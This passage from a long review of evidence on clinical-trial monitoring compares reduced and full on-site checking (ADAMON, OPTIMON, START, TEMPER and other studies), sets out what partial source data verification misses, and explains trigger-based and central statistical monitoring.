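Consent was partly an exception, and it was the only area where the researchers could match monitors' findings to auditors' findings patient by patient. Monitors had recorded 432 consent faults, and the auditors no longer counted 298 of them (69%) as faults. The researchers credit the monitors' follow-up, though the auditors may have judged some cases differently. The auditors also found 76 faults that the monitors hadn't recorded. Monitors missed faults at a similar rate in both groups, so having less to check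 doesn't seem to have made them any better at finding faults.

Brosteanu and colleagues saw no consistent decrease in faults among patients who joined a site later, under either form of monitoring, although they don't publish the figures. A decrease would be expected if monitors taught staff to avoid faults. In some of the trials, the sponsor responded too weakly to the monitors' findings to fix systematic problems.

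That weak response limits how far the result applies. All 11 trials had non-commercial sponsors. A company seeking approval for a drug may put much more pressure on a site that keeps making mistakes, and extra monitoring might then prevent more of them. The researchers expect their result to hold for commercial trials too, because complicated rules and busy hospitals also cause errors there. That is plausible, but companies may still respond to those errors differently.

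The researchers place much of the blame on the protocols, some of which had needlessly complex or ambiguous rules. For example, 89 of the eligibility findings, mostly from a single trial, came from complicated rules about which other medicines patients could take. Simplifying such a rule before the trial starts would probably do more good than paying someone to record each violation.

### How much effort reduced monitoring saved

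Extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits per patient and 2.7 times as many hours on site as reduced monitoring, so reduced monitoring saved a little over 60% of the hours. In the low-risk trials, sites with reduced monitoring had about one visit each, while sites with extensive monitoring averaged nearly five and took 5.2 times as many hours. In the intermediate-risk trials, extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many hours.

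These figures cover only work at the sites, and reducing monitoring there can create work elsewhere. *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency* (Klatte, 2022) describes a French study in which staff at Rennes University Hospital processed the same forms from 126 patients twice, once with full SDV and once with SDV of key data only. Targeted SDV cut the monitor's time from 317 hours to 140, but the data managers had to raise 587 additional queries about errors the monitor would have fixed earlier. This saved €5,841 on monitoring, while the extra queries cost €8,922.

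The result depends on an estimate that each query took half an hour of staff time. If queries took less than about 20 minutes, targeted verification would have been cheaper. The hospital was also new to the method. But the study is a good reason to count data managers' hours, which ADAMON's figures don't include, before claiming a saving.

### OPTIMON

At about the same time, researchers in France ran a second study, OPTIMON, which also randomised sites to full on-site monitoring or to a plan based on each study's risk. Its results were less reassuring. A committee that didn't know which group each site was in confirmed the main outcome. Klatte, who led a review of the evidence and obtained unpublished results from the French team, reports the figures.

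| | ADAMON | OPTIMON |
|---|---|---|
| Studies taking part | 11 randomised trials | 22 studies, 15 of them randomised trials |
| Sites analysed | 156 | 68 |
| Participants analysed | 1,618 | 759 |
| Major finding, full monitoring | 64.2% | 34% |
| Major finding, reduced monitoring | 59.2% | 40% |
| Non-inferiority margin | 0.60 in log-odds | 11% relative difference |
| Worst end of the interval | 0.33 | 22% |
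| Result | Non-inferior | Non-inferiority not shown |

OPTIMON compared the shares of participants without a major finding and found an 8% gap in favor of full monitoring. The data were compatible with a gap of up to 22%, twice the margin beyond which the study's designers had said a difference would be too large. The study therefore couldn't rule out too large a difference. It also didn't show that reduced monitoring was worse, because an 8% gap with that much uncertainty could easily be due to chance.

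The study's small size was part of the problem. The registry entry, which Veeva's *optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies* reproduces, planned for 1,800 participants, more than twice as many as the final analysis included. But reaching 1,800 might not have changed the result, because with the same 8% gap, the worst end of the interval would have been roughly 17%, still above the margin.

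The difference was largest for eligibility. Major eligibility faults remained for 12% of participants under reduced monitoring and 6% under full monitoring. Klatte suggests that checking eligibility usually requires extensive SDV, which makes sense because consent is on one form, while the reason to exclude a patient may be anywhere in years of notes. ADAMON found no such difference, so this could be a chance result in one study. Even so, cutting eligibility checks seems a bad way for a sponsor to save time.

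Consent faults were slightly less common with reduced monitoring, affecting 7% of participants compared with 10% in the other group. Sites with reduced monitoring used a modified form that let staff elsewhere check the signature before the participant enrolled. These remote checks caught 80% of the faults. A quick early check can therefore be more useful than a thorough one months later, when a monitor can only ask the patient to sign again.

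Like ADAMON, OPTIMON excluded the riskiest studies, those in the highest of its four risk levels. Neither result therefore supports reducing monitoring in, for example, a first trial of a drug with serious known dangers.

### Combining the two studies

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published a review of monitoring strategies in 2021. The reviewers screened more than 3,000 records and found only eight studies that had compared strategies prospectively. Just two, ADAMON and OPTIMON, compared risk-based with extensive monitoring. Others, such as START and TEMPER, were designed to answer different questions, which later sections cover.

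Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* reports a pooled risk ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). Participants at sites with reduced monitoring were therefore 3% more likely to have a major finding, but the true figure could be anywhere from 19% less to 33% more likely. The review concludes with moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring is not inferior.

The interval does not support so firm a conclusion. If 34% of participants have a major finding under full monitoring, as in OPTIMON, a risk ratio of 1.33 would mean 45% under reduced monitoring. If 64% do, as in ADAMON, it would mean 85%. Each increase is larger than the margin that study's researchers had set. The combined evidence is less precise than ADAMON alone because the two studies found effects in opposite directions and the pooling method accounts for that disagreement.

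The full text of the review, which Klatte reprints in her thesis, is more careful. It says that formally demonstrating non-inferiority would need more studies. The reviewers found no evidence that risk-based monitoring was inferior in any area they compared except eligibility. When they pooled findings from the four areas both studies covered, the risk ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.81 to 1.13). The pooled result is more reassuring, but it counts faults of very different seriousness together.

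In low- and intermediate-risk trials, reduced monitoring probably leaves about as many patients with major faults as full monitoring does. This conclusion is based mostly on ADAMON, the larger study, which had the clearer result.

The review also includes limited evidence on whether visits help sites in other ways. In a large cancer trial, researchers randomised 135 French centres to get a monitor's visit or no visit before they started. The visited centres recruited 302 patients and the others 271, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of patients with no follow-up data was higher at the visited centres (82% compared with 70%). The sponsor stopped the study early so that it could send monitors to centres with known problems, and nobody counted major findings. But these results don't suggest that a routine opening visit does much for recruitment or follow-up.

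### Comparisons without randomisation

Andersen and colleagues, who rechecked the three drug trials described in the previous section, later compared risk-based with "classic" monitoring in four trials (*Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials*, 2023). After the trials, staff compared about two million values with the source.

| Data | Errors with classic monitoring | Errors with risk-based monitoring |
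|---|---|---|
| All values | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| Major efficacy data | 0.28% | 0.15% |
| Major safety data | 0.67% | 0.49% |

Risk-based monitoring did slightly worse overall but better on the most important data, as a sponsor would hope, although the safety difference could be due to chance. The appendix to Hamidi and colleagues' review, *Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, shows that the comparison is somewhat less straightforward than it appears.

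Monitors in the classic trials verified only part of the data, using the same scheme as in Andersen and colleagues' earlier study, and left most participants' efficacy data unchecked. In the risk-based trial, monitors checked all the high-risk data for everyone, so for most participants they probably checked more of the efficacy data than monitors in the classic trials did. The study supports checking critical data for everyone over checking all data for a quarter of participants, but it doesn't show that sponsors can improve critical data by checking less of it.

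The comparison also included only one risk-based trial, against three classic ones. All four ran at the same three Danish sites, which removes some differences, but staff may have been more experienced or had better software by the time of the risk-based trial. Andersen and colleagues advise caution because error rates varied among the classic trials.

In 2018, Agrafiotis and colleagues looked back at 12 industry trials in which software scored each site on a set of risk indicators and recommended whether to increase, reduce or maintain monitoring there. Klatte reports that the sites' risk levels later improved in all 12 trials, and that the improvement was statistically significant in eight. Hamidi and colleagues add in their appendix that quality control visits and audits produced fewer major and critical findings in trials using this method than in traditionally monitored trials.

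The improvement in risk levels is weak evidence. A site often gets a bad score partly through bad luck, such as two staff absences in the same month, and its next score will tend to be better whatever the monitor does. The audit comparison is more relevant, but the trials were not randomly assigned to a method, and companies may well have tried the new method first in trials they expected to run smoothly.

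A smaller Japanese study from 2021 looked at a diabetes trial with 67 patients at 11 sites. Monitors verified all the data at some sites and only the first patient's data at the others. They later verified everything they had skipped and found no high-risk events, according to the same appendix. But the sponsor had chosen the sites for lighter checking based on their risk, and a problem that affects one patient in 50 could easily be absent from a trial this small.

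### Evidence since 2021

Cochrane's search ended in March 2021, and there appear to have been no randomised comparisons of more with less monitoring since. Researchers have randomised other features of monitoring, such as how sites show source records to a remote monitor. *A pilot randomised trial to compare live video versus document upload* (Dwivedi, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared live video calls with uploaded copies at Australian sites in a trial of antibiotics for bloodstream infections. Both groups had the same limited SDV, so the study didn't test whether limited SDV is enough.

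*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which advises researchers on writing trial protocols, says that some kinds of monitoring, such as central statistical monitoring, have stronger evidence than others. It doesn't give a particular amount of source data verification as an example.

*Assessing the impact of risk-based data monitoring on outcomes* (2024) still describes a lack of evidence to guide sponsors. It is a secondary analysis of a single trial, in children having heart surgery, that used targeted monitoring. Abbasi and colleagues checked I-SPY COVID's data after the treatment arms had closed. Neither study randomised sites to heavier or lighter monitoring.

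## What do partial checks fail to find?

ADAMON and OPTIMON counted the faults that remained at the end, regardless of why they had been missed. To learn which faults a full check catches and a partial one misses, researchers have to run both on the same patients, or at least at similar sites.

### The same patients, checked twice

The Rennes study ran both full and targeted verification on the same 126 patients from six trials. Targeted verification covered the key data, which were consent, eligibility, the main predictors of patient outcome, the primary endpoint and SAEs. Data managers then ran the same checks for gaps and inconsistencies on both versions of the data. The researchers counted each difference between the two final databases as an error that targeted verification had left in the data.

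Klatte reports that targeted verification left errors in 1.47% of all values and 0.78% of the key ones. The trials had 137,008 values, of which 18,124 were key, so about 2,000 errors remained, or 16 per patient. Only about 140 of them were in key data.

Those 140 errors are odd because monitors verified the key data both times, so targeted verification didn't skip them. The monitor may have overlooked them while working through a short list. Or the mistakes may be in the fully checked database, which the researchers treated as free of errors. Among the other values, which the targeted plan didn't require monitors to verify, the error rate was about 1.6%, twice the rate in the key data. That figure may be too low, because a monitor looking up key data could have noticed and fixed other mistakes.

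Most of the remaining errors were in baseline prognostic variables, which are facts about a patient's condition at the start of the trial that help predict the outcome. According to *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, the researchers concluded that the missed errors would not have affected the outcome of any of the six trials. This is plausible because staff usually record baseline facts before anyone knows which treatment the patient will get, so mistakes in them can't easily favour one group. These mistakes could still matter if the trial compares subgroups, or if the same fact decides the patient's dose.

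This is a judgement about six trials that were still running, so it should be given less weight than a comparison of final results. The study also measured only whether values matched the source, so it provides little evidence about problems that a monitor finds by reading the notes.

### Sites that switched to lighter checking

In *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan*, Kondo, Kamiyoshihara and colleagues (2021) rechecked whole sites from the 67-participant diabetes trial mentioned in the last section. All 11 sites began with full checking at roughly monthly visits. At sites that the company or its monitors already knew, monitors scored 17 items, such as the quality of the source documents, and moved the low-risk sites to a visit every three months. From then on, they checked one participant at each of these sites in full. For the other participants, they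 checked only consent, eligibility and the data from the trial's web-based response system, unless an SAE or another serious problem gave them reason to check more.

The full check after the last participant's last visit found only low-risk errors, but one of the lightly checked sites had a critical error during the trial. The monthly risk scores and central monitoring, rather than partial verification, exposed the problem, and the monitors put the site back on full checking. The plan as a whole worked, but a sponsor that copied the lighter visits without the monthly scoring might have missed the error.

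The trial also shows that one check may catch an error that another misses. Remote reviewers prompted more corrections per participant at the lightly checked sites than at the fully checked ones, probably because on-site monitors had already found some of the errors at the fully checked sites. The totals were close, at 21.8 corrections per participant under lighter checking and 24.3 under full checking. Kondo and colleagues report that lighter checking saved 30% of on-site time, but the hours they publish (9.67 per participant against 11.99) give a saving of 19%.

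In another Japanese study, of only 11 patients with kidney disease, researchers compared remote checks of high-risk items with full on-site verification. Klatte reports that the remote checks could detect 92.9% of critical process errors, apparently 13 of 14. The confidence interval runs from 68.5% to 98.7%, so remote checks could miss anywhere from about 1% to nearly a third of these errors.

### Annual visits or none

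*A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger experiment inside START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin drug treatment. The experiment randomised 196 sites in 34 countries to either annual monitoring visits (99 sites) or no routine visits (97 sites). Every site had central monitoring, and site staff checked their own work twice a year, including some SDV. The annual visits were partial checks too, since monitors verified key variables on as many charts as they could.

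The START researchers, unlike ADAMON's auditors, counted the faults that were discovered, so a higher count at the visited sites suggests that visits found faults the other checks had missed.

| Violation | Annual visits (2,107 participants) | No routine visits (2,264 participants) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 134 (6.4%) | 85 (3.8%) | 1.7 (1.1–2.7) |
| Consent | 56 (2.7%) | 41 (1.8%) | 1.3 (0.6–2.7) |
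| Eligibility | 12 (0.6%) | 1 (0.04%) | 12.2 (1.8–85.2) |
| Main endpoint reported over six months late | 23 (1.1%) | 16 (0.7%) | 1.5 (0.7–3.0) |
| Grade 4 event or unplanned hospital stay reported over six months late | 34 (1.6%) | 19 (0.8%) | 2.0 (1.1–3.7) |
| HIV drugs the protocol didn't allow | – | – | 1.4 (0.6–3.4) |
| Altered or invented data | 0 | 0 | – |

(Grade 4 events are potentially life-threatening.)

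Wyman Engen and colleagues still judged the benefit of the visits to be "minimal considering the cost", as quoted in the appendix. Many of the extra findings were paperwork errors. The most common consent error was a missing signature page from the latest form, and when the coordinating centres followed up these cases, they found no participants who had joined without proper consent. The visits also didn't clearly keep more people in the trial. Sites with visits lost track of 7.1% of participants, compared with 8.6% at sites without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

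The visits took 16,599 hours of staff time and cost just over $2 million including travel, or about $4,300 each. The visited sites had about 55 more participants with a known violation than they would have had at the other sites' rate, so finding each extra participant cost about $37,000.

This is a fair assessment of how the visits affected START's result, but it seems to undervalue the eligibility findings and the late events. If the unvisited sites enrolled ineligible people as often as the visited ones, about 12 ineligible people went unnoticed. The interval is so wide that the real number could be much smaller, but eligibility also showed the largest difference in OPTIMON, though not in ADAMON.

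Site staff were the first to identify 38% of the 13 eligibility violations, which must be five. Only one of the 13 was at an unvisited site, so staff at visited sites were the first to find at least four. Perhaps they checked their files because a monitor was coming. The numbers are tiny, but if so, part of the value of a visit comes from the checks staff make before the monitor arrives.

Late-reported events are harder to interpret because a monitor's visit can prompt a site to report a hospital stay it had forgotten, as Brosteanu and colleagues think happened in ADAMON. Without a visit, the stay may never be reported. Visited sites had 34 participants with late-reported events and unvisited sites had 19, probably because some events at the unvisited sites were never reported. At the visited sites' rate, about 18 more participants at the unvisited sites would have had a late-reported event.

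Nobody audited the START sites afterwards, so there is no count of what the annual visits missed as well.

### What monitors fear they are missing

At Basel's university hospital, von Niederhäusern and colleagues reviewed the reports of 214 monitoring visits to 43 studies. The monitors had recorded 2,961 findings. Nearly half (49.1%) concerned patients' rights, mostly consent forms, and 46.2% were administrative, such as a missing CV. Only 32 findings concerned patient safety, and the monitors recorded only three changes to an endpoint value.

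Basel's endpoint data may have contained more errors than the monitors reported. The monitors usually checked every consent form but only some of the endpoints, and they often left out of their reports anything that staff fixed on the spot. Nobody did a full check afterwards to look for other errors.

One study produced 710 of the findings. It planned to enrol more than 2,000 patients, and its staff and lead investigator were inexperienced. Because it had a low risk rating, nobody made an opening visit to train them. Three-quarters of the findings concerned patients' rights. A change of monitor also increased the count, so the site's mistakes don't explain all of it.

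The researchers interviewed three of the monitors, and all three worried about missing systematic errors. One described a site that replaced the doctor who recruited patients. If the monitor comes only once a year, he said, the new doctor may have been informing patients wrongly for nine months. At a site that enrols two patients a month, that would be 18 people. Even checking every consent form at the next visit would find the errors too late to protect these patients, because the visits are too far apart.

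Two of the monitors said they would rather check everything for a few patients than "single puzzle pieces" from many. For repeated errors, arithmetic supports this preference. The invented site from earlier has 30 participants with 1,000 values each. A monitor with 1,000 checks could cover one participant in full or a random thirtieth of everyone's values.

| Error at the site | One participant in full | 1,000 random values |
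|---|---|---|
| One value wrong for one participant | 3% | 3% |
| The same value wrong for every participant | 100% | 64% |
| The same value wrong for half the participants | 50% | 40% |
| Twenty values wrong for one participant | 3% | 49% |

The figures are the chances of finding at least one error, assuming the monitor recognises every error they see. Checking a full record works better when staff have misunderstood something and keep repeating the mistake. Scattered checks work far better when one participant's data are full of errors, for example because a temporary nurse filled in the forms. A monitor can't know beforehand which pattern to expect, so there is reason to do some of both.

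The monitors' fears are not evidence that errors got through. All three also thought that more frequent visits would improve the data, but ADAMON gives little support for that where serious faults are concerned. Monitors also have an interest in more monitoring. Still, their report that the budget limited visits more often than the risk rating did is worth taking seriously. A plan can be called "risk-based" even when the budget determines the number of visits.

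### Which check can find which error

The checks in these studies miss different errors because different errors leave different evidence. A monitor can compare selected values for everyone, compare all the values for selected participants, or read a participant's whole record as part of source data review. In the table, comparing values does not include reading the surrounding record, although in practice monitors often do both.

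| Error | Selected values for everyone | All values for selected participants | Reading whole records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value copied wrongly | Yes, if someone selected that value | Yes, for those participants | Yes, but slowly |
| Event never reported | No | No | Yes, if the event is in the notes |
| Faulty consent form | Yes, if the form is on the list | Yes, for those participants | Yes, and it may show problems with how staff obtained consent |
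| Ineligible participant | Only if a listed value gives it away | Sometimes | Usually, if the notes are complete |
| Invented data | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |

**Values copied wrongly** are the errors that SDV was designed to find and that partial checking most obviously misses. In Kondo and colleagues' trial, on-site monitoring led to corrections in 2.5% of values, but copying errors accounted for only 0.7% and missing entries for 0.1%. The rest had other causes, such as a mistake in the source document or a misunderstanding of the protocol, and a monitor who only matched numbers would have missed many of them.

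If a site never reports an event, the case report form has no entry to check against the medical notes. A monitor can find the event by reading the notes, but only if the monitor opens that participant's notes and the site's staff knew about the event. If a participant was admitted to a different hospital while on holiday, the site's records may not mention it.

**Faulty consent** is the easiest of these to check completely, because there are only a few pages to read for each participant. Those pages don't show whether the participant understood what they signed. The checks also need repeating, because sponsors revise their consent forms and a site with no errors at its first visit can have them later. In one Basel study, findings went up after the third visit because staff hadn't used a new version of the form properly for all patients.

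**Ineligible participants** are harder to find. Suppose a trial excludes people with kidney disease. Site staff tick "no" for kidney disease on the form, and the note from that day's visit also records "no", but the diagnosis is in a letter from another clinic four years earlier. The monitor will find it only by reading the file. Even under a plan for "100% verification of eligibility", a monitor could miss the problem by comparing every box only with that day's note.

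**Invented data** can pass every comparison with the patient's notes if the person who invented them wrote the same thing there. Checking that each participant exists, as the German scheme requires, should expose an invented patient, but not an invented blood pressure reading for a real patient. Reading the whole record sometimes helps, for example when a recorded clinic visit falls on a day the patient spent in intensive care elsewhere. START found no fraud in either group, but there may have been none to find, so this is little evidence of whether visits can detect it. In the European stroke trial mentioned earlier, statistical analysis found the fabrication after monitors had missed it.

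### When the average doesn't move

A participant can come to harm even when missed errors don't change the trial's average result. Most of the researchers who call missed errors harmless mean that the errors wouldn't change that result, and they are often right, because random errors mostly cancel out.

If someone with kidney disease is wrongly enrolled in a trial of 4,000 people, and the drug is dangerous for people with that condition, the participant may lose a kidney. The statistician can still rightly ignore the error, because one participant makes no visible difference to the comparison between treatments.

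Missed safety events can also harm other participants. Suppose a safety committee would stop a trial after three cases of liver failure, and three participants at three different sites develop it. If each site has a one in ten chance of not reporting its case, the committee hears of all three only 73% of the time. Otherwise the trial continues, and more people take the drug. The unreported cases could leave the trial's main estimate of how well the drug works unchanged.

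Errors can also distort a trial's result without harming its participants. Tudur Smith and colleagues reported that the apparent effect on tumour shrinkage in the British cancer trial fell sharply after verification. Scans had been missing from the database, but no participant's treatment had depended on their being there. This kind of error puts future patients at risk, because their doctors would have read an exaggerated figure.

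Timing distinguishes harm to the results from harm to participants more clearly than the amount of checking does. If a monitor corrects a wrong endpoint value two years late but before the analysis, the result is as good as if the site had recorded it correctly at first. A sponsor can therefore leave much of this checking until late in the trial and check only a sample. Finding an ineligible participant two years late helps the analysis but does almost nothing for the participant, who has already taken the drug. Kondo and colleagues checked after the last visit, which was a good test of the data but could not have protected any participants.

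Eligibility checks protect every participant only if someone checks each person before their first dose. OPTIMON showed that off-site staff can check consent forms before enrolment, and Klatte suggests trying the same with the documents that show eligibility. Checking these documents would take more work, because someone has to read them quickly while the patient waits for treatment, and the hospital has to remove names before sending them. If a drug is risky for an identifiable group, these checks are probably a better use of a monitor's time than verifying the same patients' body temperatures a year later.

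## Can central data analysis show where to look?

A sponsor that visits fewer sites has to choose which ones. The trial's own database is the cheapest guide, because the sponsor already has it and can check it as often as it likes. Central monitors use two main methods. Triggers flag a site when a measure of its performance, such as the share of forms that arrive late, passes a threshold. Statistical monitoring compares each site's data with the other sites' and flags sites that look unusual.

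Either method is useful only if flagged sites have more problems than unflagged ones. Checking this requires visiting both kinds of site, which hardly anyone has done.

### How triggers work

The trial team chooses measures it can calculate from the database and sets a threshold for each. Every few months it counts how many thresholds each site has crossed, then usually visits the sites that have crossed the most. The table shows four triggers applied to two invented sites, each of which should have sent in 200 forms. The thresholds are examples from *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), the main report of the TEMPER study.

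| Threshold | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 80% of forms received, and more than 20 outstanding | 75%, 50 outstanding: passed | 81%, 38 outstanding: not passed |
| More than 5% of values missing or under query | 6%: passed | 4.8%: not passed |
| More than half of those values outstanding for over three months | 60%: passed | 48%: not passed |
| More than 20% of patients completely withdrawn | 5%: not passed | 5%: not passed |

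If each trigger counts for one point, site A scores 3 and site B scores 0, although site B is only slightly better. The team would visit A but not B. Teams can also add a point for "general concern", for example after a worrying phone call with the site.

Most of these triggers measure how promptly staff do their paperwork. The sponsor assumes that sites that are slow with forms are also careless about consent, eligibility and reporting serious adverse events. That is plausible, but a busy site could be late with its forms and still treat its patients correctly.

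### How statistical monitoring works

Statistical monitoring software runs a standard set of tests on nearly every variable in the database, so it doesn't need a list of warning signs. The tests compare each site with the rest on measures such as averages, spread, missing values and the share of visits at weekends, and each test gives a p-value for the difference.

Suppose a site with 20 patients reports an average systolic blood pressure of 132, while the average elsewhere is 140 and patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15. If all the sites treated the same kind of patient, the p-value for this difference would be about 0.02. But hospitals treat different populations. If the sites' true averages vary with a standard deviation of 4, the p-value rises to 0.13. Many systems use mixed-effects models, which allow for this variation between sites.

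Now suppose that each patient's blood pressure at this site hardly changes from visit to visit, which gives a p-value of 0.0001, and that the share of missing values is ordinary, with a p-value of 0.5. A common way to get one score per site is to take a weighted geometric mean of the p-values, as *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes. With equal weights, the score is the cube root of 0.13 × 0.0001 × 0.5, or about 0.019. If the three tests are independent, only about one normal site in 1,800 would score that low. Real systems run hundreds of tests and give less weight to those that overlap.

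Too little variation in a site's data can reveal a problem that SDV would probably miss. Venet, Doffagne and colleagues (2012), in *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials*, give an example from an eye trial. One patient had a blood pressure of 130/80 at six visits in a row and 120/80 at the next three, with a breathing rate of 16 breaths a minute at all nine. Each value is plausible and could match the notes, but staff had apparently carried the numbers forward from one visit to the next.

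In another trial, several sites in one country reported unusual averages for the same measurement. Inspectors found that the sites all had equipment from one miscalibrated batch. In a psychiatric trial that required a score below 20 for entry, scores fell just before patients were randomised, and two-thirds of patients qualified instead of the expected half. The researchers think investigators were lowering scores to get patients in, much as Poisson altered dates in Montreal. Most of the paper's authors worked for drug companies or IDDI, a research company. They chose the examples to illustrate the method, so these cases don't show how often it works.

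Statistical monitoring needs a reasonable amount of data, so it is weak at small sites and early in a trial, when a warning would be most useful. It can't find a missing signature on a consent form that never enters the database. It is also poor at detecting mistakes that many sites share. In ICON6, doctors at many hospitals graded high blood pressure on an outdated scale, so a site making this mistake wouldn't have looked unusual.

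### TEMPER's flagged and unflagged sites

TEMPER tested triggers in three cancer trials run by the UK Medical Research Council's trials unit at University College London. Each trial had more than 100 sites and planned to enrol more than 1,000 patients. The trial teams used their existing triggers to choose 42 sites to visit between 2013 and 2016. Software matched each one with a site from the same trial that had a similar number of patients and had been recruiting for about as long, but had a much lower trigger score. The average score was 4.0 at the flagged sites and 0.8 at the matched sites. Monitors visited the two sites in each pair close together, usually within four weeks, and planned the same checks at both.

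Stenning and colleagues counted major and critical findings that the trial office didn't already know about. A committee that didn't know which sites had been flagged reviewed the grading.

| Sites with at least one new finding | Flagged (42) | Unflagged (42) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major or critical | 37 (88%) | 34 (81%) | 7 (−8 to 23) |
| The same, without re-consent | 36 (86%) | 25 (60%) | 26 (8 to 44) |
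| The same, without any consent findings | 29 (69%) | 19 (45%) | 24 (3 to 44) |
| Critical only | 15 (36%) | 8 (19%) | 17 (−2 to 35) |

The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of 30 points, between 70% and 40%. They found a difference of 7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Four in five of the unflagged sites, which nobody would normally have visited at that time, had a serious fault that the office had missed.

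Re-consent explains much of this. When new safety information appears, a sponsor may ask enrolled patients to sign an updated consent form, and sites often did this late or not at all. Findings about re-consent were so common that the groups could differ only a little. They also usually concerned minor changes to the list of side effects. The review committee recommended an analysis without the re-consent findings before anyone had seen the results, so the 26-point difference did not come from researchers looking for a better number after a disappointing one.

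Even this more favourable result is too weak a basis for deciding which sites not to visit. Suppose a trial has 100 sites and monitors visit the ten with the highest scores. At TEMPER's rates excluding consent findings, about seven of those ten would have a serious fault, but so would about 41 of the other 90, so the visits would reach roughly one in seven of the sites with serious faults. Ten sites picked at random would include about five with serious faults, so the triggers help only a little. This estimate assumes that the matched sites are typical of all unflagged sites. They may not be, because the researchers chose them to resemble the flagged sites in size.

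The comparison also slightly favored the triggers. Monitors checked a median of 44 consent forms at flagged sites and 35 at the others, and members of the trial team, who knew which sites were flagged, went only to those sites. The extra consent forms can't explain the gap that remains after leaving out consent findings, but the trial team's presence might explain part of it.

Only three individual triggers showed even a modest link with serious findings: slow answers to queries, known breaches of the protocol, and general concern. Late forms and high recruitment, both popular triggers, had no clear value. The research nurse's role may be a better predictor. Serious findings were less likely at sites where the nurse handled more of the trial's tasks. There was a weaker tendency for them to be more likely where the lead doctor handled more. The researchers suggest that an overstretched doctor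 without enough support is a risk. However, they tested many possible predictors in only 94 visits, so some of these links could be due to chance.

None of the findings suggested a safety problem across a whole trial or a bias toward one treatment. But the visits uncovered 25 unreported SAEs or similar events and 12 unreported endpoints, which a trigger based on late forms is unlikely to catch.

### Could the trial office have found the faults itself?

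The trial office might have been able to find the faults without site visits, though triggers may have been bad at choosing which sites to visit. In *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020) reported a review of TEMPER's 312 major and critical findings. Three researchers, two of whom had worked on TEMPER, looked for a central check or a change of procedure that would have dealt with each finding. The team proposed 56 such measures and asked people who work on trials whether they were feasible. They concluded that the office could have detected or prevented 306 of the findings (98%).

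If sites kept a log of which patients had signed the updated consent form, the office could chase missing signatures. This would address 163 findings, more than half of that total. For the original consent forms, the office could check a copy before the patient is randomised, as OPTIMON's staff did. Some trials at the unit were already doing this by 2018.

Cragg and colleagues reasonably call the 98% a best case. Nobody tested whether the measures would have caught these faults. Some of the measures were already partly in place in the three trials, and the faults still happened. Introducing all the measures together would be laborious and expensive, and some can't be combined. The researchers also knew what had gone wrong when they designed the measures, and they accept that a new trial using all of them could turn up different faults.

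The feasibility survey also provided weak evidence, because only 87 of the 450 people invited replied (19%), including 12 of 207 doctors, and most of those invited worked at the unit or on its trials. Respondents doubted the feasibility of some of the most useful ideas for finding unreported events, such as searching national hospital records for admissions. Deaths are easier to find because trials can get them from a registry, as the British trial in advanced cancer did.

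The six remaining findings show how much central checks depend on what sites report. In two of them, the site had wrongly answered "no" to a direct question on the form about whether a particular kind of serious event had occurred. To catch other unreported SAEs, the researchers recommend regularly asking sites whether patients have been in hospital. That should help when staff have forgotten to file a separate report, but not if they answer this question wrongly too.

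In an earlier review from the same unit, published in 2012, Julie Bakobaki and colleagues reached a similar figure. They looked at reports of monitoring visits in a trial of an HIV prevention gel, which enrolled 9,385 women at six sites in east and southern Africa. Venet and colleagues report that 76 (28%) of the 268 findings from these visits had also been identified in the central database. Central checks could have found another 179 (67%) if they had been in place, and only 13 (5%) required a site visit to detect.

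The definition of a central check here is quite broad. In a preliminary count with slightly different totals, Bakobaki (2011), in *Central and on-site monitoring*, lists 141 findings that other central methods might have caught. For half of them, a programmer could have written a new database rule. Most of the others would have required sites to send in documents, such as consent forms and logs of specimen tests, which someone in the office would still have had to read. The faults that only a visit could reveal included medicines copied wrongly from the notes and staff who didn't follow their own written procedures.

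Both reviews examined whether central checks could have found the faults that monitors found. Neither measured how many false alarms the checks would raise or what faults the monitors had missed.

### The Oxford comparison

Statistical flags did much better than TEMPER's triggers in a small comparison at the University of Oxford. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) describes a large international trial in which every site already had a routine visit every nine months. Over one year, a senior monitor made thorough visits to 12 sites that statistical monitoring had flagged and nine that it hadn't. The monitor had findings at 11 of the 12 flagged sites and two of the other nine. A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 500.

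For comparison, the researchers chose nine sites with low statistical scores that the trial's own staff in each country thought might have problems. This makes the result more impressive, because the software apparently did better than the people who knew the sites.

But most of what the monitor found was minor. Ten flagged sites and two comparison sites had faults that the researchers describe as signs of "sloppy practice". Only one site, which had been flagged, had serious findings. TEMPER counted only serious findings, and by that standard the result would be one of 12 flagged sites against none of nine comparison sites, which is hardly evidence that flagging works. The two studies may also have graded faults differently, so these results don't show that Oxford's sites were far better run than TEMPER's.

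The published account is a short conference abstract, and it doesn't mention any attempt to keep the monitor from knowing which sites the software had flagged. A monitor who expects trouble may look harder. The researchers conclude that visits guided by statistics are more efficient than routine ones. That seems likely for finding minor carelessness, but 21 visits in one trial can't show that it's safe to stop visiting low-scoring sites.

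### The stroke study

The best-known success for central data checks came in the Second European Stroke Prevention Study, which tested aspirin and dipyridamole in 7,040 patients between 1989 and 1995. One of its 60 centres enrolled 438 people. Most were real patients with the right kind of illness, but they never received the trial drugs.

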